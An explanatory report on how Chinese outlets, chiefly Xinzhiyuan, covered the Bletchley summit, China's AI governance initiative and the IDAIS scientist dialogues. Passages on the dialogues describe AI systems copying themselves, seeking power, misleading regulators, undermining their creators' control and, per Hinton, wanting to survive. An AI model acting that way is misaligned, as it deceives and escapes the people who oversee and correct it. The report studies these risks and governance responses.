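# How the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (AI Era) has covered AI safety dialogues and summits

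## What Xinzhiyuan is and how its articles are made

Xinzhiyuan (新智元), which uses the English name AI Era, is a Chinese news outlet that covers artificial intelligence. Yang Jing (杨静) founded it in 2015. It publishes mainly through WeChat, the Tencent app that most people in China use to send messages and read articles.

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed a statement on the risks of AI. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese government had issued its own principles for governing AI internationally, and Chinese and Western scientists had begun a series of meetings on AI safety. Chinese scholars have also signed public statements about the dangers of AI. Chinese readers might expect to hear about all this from Xinzhiyuan, among other outlets. What they would learn depends a good deal on how Xinzhiyuan puts its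 articles together. For English-speaking readers, it also depends on what happens to the articles after they leave WeChat.

### Origins

*The WeChat AI Field Guide*, a guide to Chinese AI media, has the fullest short account of the outlet in English. It was published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter that relies on WeChat for much of its coverage. Yang started Xinzhiyuan seven years before ChatGPT, while she was a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body affiliated with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, so the outlet was close to the country's AI researchers from the start. ChinaTalk counts it among the first and most successful attempts to build a media business around AI in China.

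ChinaTalk's statement that Xinzhiyuan hosted the inaugural World AI Conference (WAIC) in 2016 is doubtful. WAIC is the name of the government-backed conference that Shanghai holds every year, which seems to have begun in 2018. *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a Chinese compilation of speeches from the conference, says it took place at Shanghai's West Bund from 17 to 19 September 2018. In his speech there, Jack Ma, then chairman of the technology company Alibaba, discussed why it mattered that Shanghai was holding such an event, when earlier ones had belonged mostly to technicians and engineers. That alone would not prove that 2018 was the first year, but Yuan (2025), in *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND EXCHANGE*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, counted the July 2025 conference as the eighth, which puts the first annual conference in 2018.

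Most likely, Xinzhiyuan held its own event in 2016 under the same or a similar name, and ChinaTalk confused the two. The mix-up matters because the Chinese government has used the Shanghai conference for its AI diplomacy. A reader who believed ChinaTalk would think that Xinzhiyuan had founded an event it might later have to report on.

### How an article reaches its readers

Xinzhiyuan runs a WeChat Official Account, a publishing channel inside the app. ChinaTalk compares these accounts to Substack newsletters. Anyone can open one, and WeChat delivers its articles to subscribers' feeds, where they can be shared. Government bodies, public services, state and independent news media, and companies all publish through these accounts, so a Xinzhiyuan post can appear in the same feed as an announcement from a ministry or from a company that Xinzhiyuan writes about.

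Official Accounts often restrict comments, so a reader who doubts a claim may find no correction or argument below the article. For more discussion, ChinaTalk recommends other sites, including the question-and-answer forum Zhihu, where engineers from AI companies sometimes discuss their own work.

No reliable figure for Xinzhiyuan's readership is available. ChinaTalk suggests that the outlet reaches many people in China's AI community but gives no subscriber count. That reach would make Xinzhiyuan influential among people who work on AI or follow it closely, but it isn't evidence of a mass audience.

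### What is in the feed

ChinaTalk describes Xinzhiyuan's output as a mix of repackaged stories from Western technology media, accessible explanations of new research, and material for enthusiasts. It finds little original reporting but still recommends the account as a single place to keep up with Chinese AI news. This assessment is the judgement of regular readers and is not based on a count of articles. Xinzhiyuan does do some modest first-hand work. One of the two articles ChinaTalk suggests to newcomers is a test of OpenAI's programming model GPT-5-Codex by Xinzhiyuan's own team. The other explains the *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

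"Repackaged" can mean anything from a close translation to a new article that borrows only the facts. The difference matters for events such as a summit in England or an open letter from American scientists. If Xinzhiyuan works from Western reports, a Western journalist has already made some of the choices about which facts to include. Xinzhiyuan's own contribution would be in the headline, order, emphasis and cuts, which can be judged only by comparing the two texts.

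Xinzhiyuan's closest competitors are similar outlets with somewhat different emphases. QbitAI (量子位), a media startup that also concentrates on AI, writes accessibly and follows popular trends. ChinaTalk's sample articles from it include one on how programming with AI is changing Haidian, Beijing's technology district. Synced (机器之心), which also dates from 2015, stays closer to the research and keeps its own directory of AI models. ChinaTalk lists all three as outlets to read for headlines. For original reporting, it recommends LatePost (晚点) for interviews with founders and inside information about companies, and GeekPark (极客公园) for long articles on the technology industry. It calls GeekPark one of the few Chinese technology outlets that consistently produce such work. Xinzhiyuan's thin original reporting is therefore common among Chinese outlets of its kind.

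In one headline, Xinzhiyuan presents itself as committed to pursuing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Many of the scientists who sign warnings about AI regard that goal as dangerous. The headline, "新智元ALL in ASI英雄帖", is from a post listed under the name 新智元 on traeai, a website that collects articles and adds machine-written summaries. 英雄帖 means roughly "a summons to heroes", the invitation that calls fighters to a gathering in Chinese martial-arts fiction, and Chinese companies often use the phrase for recruitment notices. The post is probably a recruitment notice rather than a news story, so it is weak evidence of how Xinzhiyuan reports.

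### From WeChat to 36Kr and into English

Xinzhiyuan's articles first appear in Chinese on WeChat. 36Kr (36氪), a Chinese business and technology outlet, republishes them with permission on its own website, where readers don't need a WeChat account, and translates some into English. Many people outside China who come across a Xinzhiyuan article will do so on 36Kr's site.

Chinese portals can lengthen the chain by republishing articles. On 21 August 2026 the technology section of Sina, a large portal, carried 36Kr's *2026世界机器人大会* (2026), an article about that year's World Robot Conference. Sina named 36Kr as the source and linked the name to an article page on WeChat, so a careful reader could compare the copy with the original. The article was 36Kr's own and had nothing to do with Xinzhiyuan, but portals could republish articles from any outlet on WeChat in the same way.

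36Kr says it "connects and serves" startups, large technology companies, traditional firms, investors, local governments and individuals. Serving local governments gives it a commercial reason, in addition to the legal ones, to avoid text that would embarrass officials.

An essay by the writer Zilan Qian shows what can drop out. Qian had written for ChinaTalk, in English, about why American companies build AI girlfriends and Chinese companies AI boyfriends, and 36Kr published a much shorter Chinese translation. Qian then listed the differences:

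- The translator replaced Qian's opening, which compared what American and Chinese regulators worry about, with a new introduction.
- The whole section on the Chinese government's motives disappeared. Qian had connected the regulation of AI boyfriends with the low birth rate and with the government's past use of the label "leftover women" for women who stay single. The translation kept the stigma and left out who had created it.
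- A passage on the Chinese app Talkie, which had vanished from the American App Store, also went. Qian had discussed the app as a possible threat to American national security.
- The translator reduced a detailed account of how companies make money from sexual content to little more than its main claim.
- Where Qian had written "inside the Great Firewall", meaning China's system of internet censorship, the Chinese text had "inside the Great Wall".

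Qian suspected two reasons, political sensitivity and the essay's length. Length could explain several of the cuts, but it cannot explain the last change, which replaces one short phrase with another and removes the sentence's only reference to censorship.

This example doesn't involve Xinzhiyuan, and the translation went in the opposite direction, from English into Chinese. It is also one author's account of one essay. But it shows that 36Kr, which handles many of Xinzhiyuan's articles, was willing at least once to remove political analysis in a way that left the author's argument incomplete. Xinzhiyuan also has to translate from English into Chinese whenever it repackages a Western story. If 36Kr then translates the article into English, an American or British scientist's words will have gone through two translations and at least two sets of editors. A sentence missing from the English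 version might have been dropped at either stage, so the Chinese text on WeChat is the only safe basis for a claim about what Xinzhiyuan printed. WeChat has a button that translates an entire article, which avoids 36Kr's editors, but ChinaTalk rates the results as mediocre compared with ChatGPT's.

Chinese editors face political limits at every stage of this chain. After the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the Communist Party adopted a policy of "public opinion guidance", based on the conviction that it must control news and public discussion to keep the regime stable. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) traces the policy to the present. In 2013, early in Xi Jinping's rule, an internal Party directive known as Document 9 rejected "the West's idea of journalism", meaning journalism that serves the public independently of the Party. Later that year the Party began calling on media to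 spread "positive energy", which in practice meant stressing good news and holding back criticism. In March 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, co-organised a forum in the city of Zhengzhou on using AI to produce and distribute positive energy. AI is itself a delicate subject because, as China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* explains, the Party treats it as a strategic priority and a point of national pride. Editors therefore have some reason to prefer stories about Chinese progress to stories about danger. The topic is not banned, though, since the Chinese government has itself signed an international statement on AI risk. Neither publication describes any instruction to Xinzhiyuan, so it would be a guess to blame censorship for a particular omission in its articles.

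### The surviving record

Xinzhiyuan's older articles are hard to find outside WeChat. For example, traeai's copy of the "summons to heroes" post contains only a WeChat notice that the reader's "environment is abnormal" and that the reader must complete a verification. The site's software still generated a summary, which mentions the missing text but also describes the article as lacking technical depth and novelty, and gave it a score of 3.5. Such summaries are poor evidence of Xinzhiyuan's views on AI safety.

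One Xinzhiyuan article on the events that began in 2023 is available in full, a July 2026 report on a petition about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). Xinzhiyuan also published an article on six AI pioneers in November 2025. Both appeared at least two years after the Bletchley summit. Searches of the open web have turned up no Xinzhiyuan articles on that summit, the Chinese government's October 2023 principles or the scientists' dialogues.

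Xinzhiyuan may still have covered these events. It relies largely on Western technology news, which offered plenty of material in November 2023, and anything it wrote may still be on WeChat, where ordinary searches don't reach. Reports in other Chinese media show what Chinese editors were able to print about the events, but not what Xinzhiyuan chose to print.

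## The Bletchley summit and China's Global AI Governance Initiative

China had already set out its position on international AI governance when its delegation went to Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two weeks earlier, on 18 October, President Xi Jinping had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas investment and infrastructure programme. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the Initiative as the most comprehensive document China had issued on the subject.

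### What the Initiative asks for

The Initiative is a list of suggestions without obligations or deadlines, and several concern safety. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, calls for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It also calls for developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Under the Initiative, countries should work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and major countries in particular should be careful with its military uses. The text mentions "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" but does not describe what might happen if human control failed.

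Much of the rest of the initiative is about access to AI. The Chinese government says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use it, and open-source terms should make it widely available. The government objects to "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It names no country, but the obvious target is US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The US Department of Commerce had tightened those restrictions on 17 October, the day before Xi's announcement, as Henshall (2023) reported for TIME in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the first version of the rules was already a year old.

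The Initiative also calls for companies that sell AI abroad to obey local law, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". Given the Communist Party's policy of guiding public opinion, the clause on manipulation and interference is as much defensive as it is a principle of good conduct. The Initiative also supports United Nations discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and a larger say for developing countries.

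### The summit of 1 and 2 November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, defended his decision to invite China after his predecessor Liz Truss criticised it. He said a serious AI strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers.

Wu Zhaohui (吴朝晖), China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November. He shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip rules two weeks earlier. Other Chinese participants included representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI.

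Reports of Wu's speech differ in what they leave out. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, follows the Initiative closely. It mentions mutual respect, better management of technological risk, more representation for developing countries, and a mechanism in which every country takes part. Concordia AI adds that Wu called for AI to remain under human control. Henshall reported two more points, both awkward for the Americans. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which some in the West had begun to question because anyone can misuse a model once it is public. He also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took that as an allusion to the chip restrictions.

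Xinhua's dispatch reports what China asked for at Bletchley, but it omits the defence of open release and the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the other governments agreed to that same day. Perhaps the reporter filed too early or was told to write only about the delegation.

The declaration China signed is much more alarming than the Initiative. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) singles out frontier AI, along with some narrower systems that could do harm. It warns of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. Developers do not fully understand what such systems can do, so the risks are hard to predict. The governments worry most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They accept that there is potential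 for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but do not mention human extinction.

The promises of cooperation are much looser. The governments resolved to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI, to act on them "as appropriate", to support an international network of safety research, and to meet again in 2024. Each would write its own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". The governments also welcomed efforts to help developing countries build AI capacity, which suited China. But the Declaration contains nothing on an equal right to develop AI, on export controls or on a new UN institution.

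By signing the Bletchley Declaration, the Chinese government endorsed a warning of catastrophe that it had not made in its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier. Signing had few consequences for the government because the Declaration is not binding. It may have mattered more to Chinese editors, because an article about catastrophic risk could now cite a statement that Beijing had signed.

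Observers disagreed about how much China's presence mattered. Sunak called its signature "a good start". Drexel thought cooperation remained unlikely while the United States was waging something close to economic war on China's AI industry. He also reported a common complaint among American diplomats that China subordinates shared problems, such as climate change, to its rivalry with Washington. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated while their relations were bad. That example shows that rivals can agree on a narrow danger, though they may not do so in this case. The treaty also imposed real duties, which the Declaration does not.

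### Two accounts for Chinese readers

The search also found no surviving Xinzhiyuan articles on the government's later moves, but it did not cover every site that might carry one. Chinese editors write "Bletchley" in at least two ways, 布莱切利 and 布莱奇利, so a search for one can miss articles that use the other. Both spellings appear on Huanqiu (环球网), the website of the state-run newspaper Global Times, which gave its readers two long articles about the summit.

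The earlier article, Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明*, came from the Shanghai outlet The Paper and appeared on 2 November 2023. Its headline announces the first global statement on AI, signed by "China and others, 28 countries in all", and the European Union. The writer drew almost entirely on Xinhua for China's part in the summit and largely on British and American media for the rest. As a result, the article describes at some length how Britain and the United States disagreed, but reports no disagreement between China and the West. It says Sunak cared most about extremely powerful future models, while Vice President Kamala Harris stressed the harm that AI was already doing. It mentions neither the chip restrictions nor Wu's defence of open release.

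The Paper gave a stronger warning about AI than the Declaration did, which is a counterexample to the assumption that Chinese editors tone down Western warnings. It reported that the Declaration acknowledges a theoretical threat of extinction and draws particular attention to the language models of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Declaration does neither, and it names no company. The extinction claim appears in a passage that the writer credits to American media, so it probably came from their coverage.

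The Paper also covered a quarrel over regulation that broke out among leading AI researchers just before the summit. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, thought AI might endanger humanity's existence and wanted stricter rules. Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta at the time and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with them, thought the fear was overblown, as did the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng. VentureBeat reported that their side even suspected large technology firms of using a conspiracy theory to consolidate power. Business Insider quoted Hinton's reply that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

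That reply isn't in The Paper's version, which gives LeCun and Ng the stronger arguments. LeCun warns that the wrong rules, adopted in haste, could concentrate power and damage competition, and Ng warns that exaggerated fear will crush open-source AI and stifle innovation. Hinton and Bengio get half a sentence, which garbles their position by saying they call for regulation because a dangerous "AI doomsday theory" (末日论) might arise without it. "Doomsday theory" is what their opponents called their view, not what they feared.

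The article then partly restores the balance by reporting a warning from 24 experts, among them the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, that advanced AI will threaten human existence in the coming decades. (Judging from Concordia AI's summaries, the writer appears to have merged a joint article by 24 authors with the statement from the scientists' meeting at Ditchley Park.) It ends with Elon Musk, who doubts that people can control something far more intelligent than themselves. The Paper offers no opinion of its own on who is right.

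Cui and Chen (2023) wrote *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止"智能叛变"?* for Global Times about a week after the summit. They asked in their headline whether the Declaration could prevent a "mutiny" by intelligent machines, but their article is much calmer than The Paper's. They interviewed Chinese experts instead of relying on Western reports. They translated the Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" as 无意识控制, roughly "unconscious control". Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, then explained the term as hallucination, in which chatbots produce convincing falsehoods because of flaws in their training data. A reader would conclude that the governments at Bletchley had been worried about wrong answers rather than control.

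The supposed mutiny was an industrial accident in South Korea, in which a robot killed a worker because it could not tell him from a box of farm produce. Huang Xiaoqing (黄晓庆), the founder of the robot maker Dataa, recommended special instructions or control through the cloud to keep robots from harming people. His advice is sensible for factory machines but has little to do with frontier AI.

Cui and Chen cover the politics better. Their main source is Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who attended the summit and has signed open letters on AI risk. Zeng said the next meeting would be more complete if 40 or more countries were invited, since real cooperation requires the courage to listen to more voices. He acknowledged that Bletchley had not been purely Western, but said only the United Nations was suitable for governing AI in the fullest sense. The article puts this remark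 right after the Initiative's passage on a UN institution, so Zeng and the government appear to make the same case. Liang Huaixin (梁怀新), of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said the world still lacked binding rules that all sides accepted, and that such rules should address Western control of AI platforms, among other problems.

Both articles give China's official position without criticism. They differ on existential risk, which The Paper exaggerated and Global Times came close to dismissing. Since the same website ran both within ten days, its editors cannot have been following a single official line on the subject.

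### The official line since 2023

The Chinese government has kept to the Initiative's themes and built organisations around them. In February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris, Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. On 26 July 2025, in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in the city, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A commentary on a city government website, the Shanghai Information Office's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025), reports Li's warning that without coordination AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, which restates the Initiative's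 complaint about monopolies.

A year later, on 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the organisation's founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference the next day. It was the first time he had attended in person, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026). In the official summary, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he again asks that AI stay "always under human control" and objects to countries that overstretch the idea of national security. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three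 days later a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. In 2023 the government had asked for talks on an institution within the UN framework. The new organisation is an independent body based in Shanghai, although it professes the purposes of the UN Charter and the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

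## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

On 18 October 2023, the day Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists began three days of talks at an English country house on how to prevent disasters caused by AI. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and each time Chinese scientists have signed a joint statement whose proposals go much further than the Initiative's.

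Web searches for Xinzhiyuan's name together with the Chinese names of the Beijing and Shanghai meetings found no articles. The searches did not include the names of the other three meetings, so the lack of results is even weaker evidence that Xinzhiyuan did not cover those. The organisers publish their statements in Chinese as well as English, so Xinzhiyuan could have covered the dialogues without relying on Western reporters. Chinese readers could also learn about the dialogues from notices by Tsinghua University in Beijing and a report on Huanqiu.

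### The four conveners

Andrew Yao (姚期智) and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) convened the first meeting jointly with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

Yao, who is from Shanghai, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He runs two of Tsinghua's institutes, and the founders of many of China's top technology companies took his course there, as the reporter Meaghan Tobin notes. Some people who read Xinzhiyuan for work probably have a boss whom Yao taught. He also has a semi-official role. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists him among the leaders of the AI safety network CnAISDA.

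Zhang's standing comes largely from business. He was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), and he is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. A Chinese reader could hardly dismiss a warning from either man as foreign pressure, and Zhang's has the added credibility of his experience running a technology company.

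FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, organised the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has hosted or co-hosted the later ones. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place from 18 to 20 October at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire, according to Tsinghua AIR. The organisers' page dates it to 31 October, the day they released the statement. FAR.AI hosted the meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute.

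They wanted governments to make developers register every model above a certain capability level and submit frontier models to independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the full statement in Chinese and English. Registration would extend to open-source copies and derivatives, which would make open release considerably more burdensome without forbidding it. China's vice minister Wu Zhaohui defended open release at Bletchley less than two weeks later.

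The Chinese text is stronger than the English in at least two places. In the English version, the signatories believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". Both versions require developers to satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the red lines, but the Chinese makes this a condition of obtaining the regulators' approval (批准), which sounds more like a licence.

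The scientists first met at Ditchley, and their meeting ended 12 days before the governments' summit at Bletchley Park. The two meetings are easy to confuse, and Gardels, in his Noema article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, wrongly says the scientists first met at Bletchley Park.

A Financial Times report from the eve of the summit has caused similar confusion. It said that several Chinese academics attending the summit had signed a statement warning that advanced AI "will pose" an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. Yao and Zhang had put their names to two documents that month, the Ditchley statement and a joint article by 24 authors, a version of which *Science* published in 2024. The newspaper was describing the Ditchley statement, which matches the report almost word for word on existential risk and in its demands for registration, audits and rapid shutdown. The statement's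 call for a third of research budgets was rounded to 30 per cent in the report.

The Financial Times reported a call for an international regulatory body, but the signatories had asked only for "an international coordination process" and a network of research and governance institutions. The newspaper's "will" is also firmer than the wording of the English statement, though it matches the Chinese. The reporters may have worked from the Chinese text, or they may simply have dropped the hedge. Any Chinese outlet that translated the Financial Times instead of using the official text would have told its readers that Yao was calling for an international regulator, which he had not yet done.

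### Beijing and the red lines, March 2024

The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace, with BAAI as the Chinese host. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) calls it China's first high-level closed-door forum on "AI security". The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so an English reader might think the meeting was about cybersecurity. The same notice calls BAAI the "Institute of Wisdom", after part of its Chinese name.

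Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 people signed the statement, 13 of whom worked in China. Besides Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, they included Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan (薛澜), a Tsinghua dean who studies AI governance. Zhang Peng (张鹏), who founded the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang (李航), head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance, also signed.

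The Ditchley statement had asked for red lines without saying where they should lie. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five, and describes the list as incomplete:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems with similar or greater abilities.
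- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely it is, or how able it is, to cross any of the other lines.

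Most of these lines limit what a system is able to do, but the line on power limits what it actually does. Before a developer released a system, a regulator could test whether it was able to copy itself, but would find it much harder to predict whether it would seek influence, or to decide how much influence is undue. "Substantially" and "serious" are just as vague. The signatories knew this, and called for methods to make the lines precise before any system came close to crossing them.

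They were firmer about enforcement. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and governments would register large models and training runs. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. This penalty fits poorly with the Chinese government's complaints about "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", although the audit would apply to every country.

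On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' description of officials they do not name, so it is weak evidence of government policy.

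### Venice, September 2024

The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, held the third meeting at the institute's house in Venice. Most accounts date it to 5 to 8 September 2024. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) gives 6 to 8 September, which better fits a three-day programme; the 5th was probably for arrivals.

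The organisers' page lists 12 signatories from Chinese institutions, including Yao, Zhang, Fu, Xue, Zeng and Tang Jie (唐杰), the chief scientist of Zhipu AI. Another version of the list, on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, omits Zhang. This is most likely a mistake, since he was a convener and appears in the group's photographs from Venice.

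The signatories mainly wanted governments to treat AI safety as a "global public good", which benefits every country and on which rivals can work together while competing over everything else in AI. They proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on registration, accident reporting and "tripwires", warning signs that set off a planned response. Developers would have to make a safety case before releasing a model above a certain level of capability. This is a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Testing alone would not be enough, because it gives only a rough understanding of a model.

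They also wanted research into verification, so that a government could check what developers, and eventually other governments, said about their AI systems. Auditors could do some of this checking, software records would allow more, and mechanisms built into AI chips might one day help. This is the most useful part for relations between China and the United States, because neither government would accept limits on its own AI if it could not tell whether the other was keeping to them.

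Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) contains the whole statement in Chinese, including the passages on chips and market access. The institute took the article from the Safe AI Forum's WeChat account, so the Chinese text was available on the app where Xinzhiyuan publishes. The translation is close, but a few phrases are softer. For example, the English says many experts expect AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence "imminently", while the Chinese says only that many expect it sooner than the coming decades.

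Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute, printed a slightly different version of the document for English readers in Noema. In it, funds for safety research would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, while Tsinghua's text has "a significant fraction". Gardels probably had an earlier draft. The Ditchley statement had already described AI safety as a global public good, though Gardels presented this meeting as the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as one. The repetition is harder to spot in Chinese because the 2023 translators wrote "common interest" (共同利益) and the 2024 translators wrote "public good" (公共产品).

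Gardels compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957 and helped prepare several arms control treaties. The comparison reasonably describes what the group hopes to become, but Pugwash earned its reputation through treaties that governments signed, and no government has yet adopted an IDAIS statement as a treaty.

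### Shanghai and Hinton's visit, July 2025

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as a hub for policy dialogues and side events, so the timing gave the scientists easy access to officials and executives. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum.

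Geoffrey Hinton's presence attracted the most attention. Hinton had signed the Beijing red lines, and several accounts list him as a participant in the Beijing meeting. But Liang and Chen report in *Geoffrey Hinton's first China visit* that he first came to the country in July 2025, so he must have joined that meeting from abroad. On 24 July he and other experts met Chen Jining (陈吉宁), the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, who told them that AI was a strategic priority for the city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Two days later Hinton, one of the best-known believers in existential risk, spoke at the conference, a Chinese government event. Jin and Qian (2025) report in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that he warned that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people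 give them.

The list has 32 signatories, 15 of them from Chinese institutions. Yao, Zhang, Fu and Xue signed again, and two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, joined them. Zeng Yi is missing from the list.

The statement, known in Chinese as the Shanghai Consensus (上海共识), is about human control of AI and alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what people intend. Its central claim is that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The signatories ask governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring of advanced models, and to agree on red lines that other countries can verify. They also want researchers to design systems that are safe from the start.

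Huanqiu reported the meeting in a single short article, which gets the subject right but omits most of the content. It says that evidence of systems deceiving their developers suggests that AI smarter than people might escape control in the future. The scientists' strongest point was that some systems undermine human control now, but the article uses this only to support a prediction. It mentions none of the three demands. It does compare the new statement with the Beijing one, which it says urged the industry to put a 紧箍咒 on AI. Any Chinese reader would recognize this as the spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head in the novel *Journey to the West*. But the article does not list the red lines, so readers learn that AI needs restraint but not what it should be unable to do.

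Huanqiu also describes the Shanghai statement as the first call on the world's governments and researchers to ensure alignment and human control, as does Yicai Global. This is false, because the Ditchley signatories had asked for both in 2023. The claim may have come from a press release that both outlets used. It suited Shanghai, which Yao praised that week for its advantages as a centre for AI safety governance.

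### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as the Safe AI Forum's partner. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang both signed the declaration.

This time the scientists wrote mainly about people who misuse AI. They predicted that individuals and groups with very few resources would gain some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. They described biological attacks as a slower version of the same problem, and mentioned loss of control only briefly, as a future danger. The narrower subject has a political advantage because neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to shut down its hospitals. The scientists wrote that both governments have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

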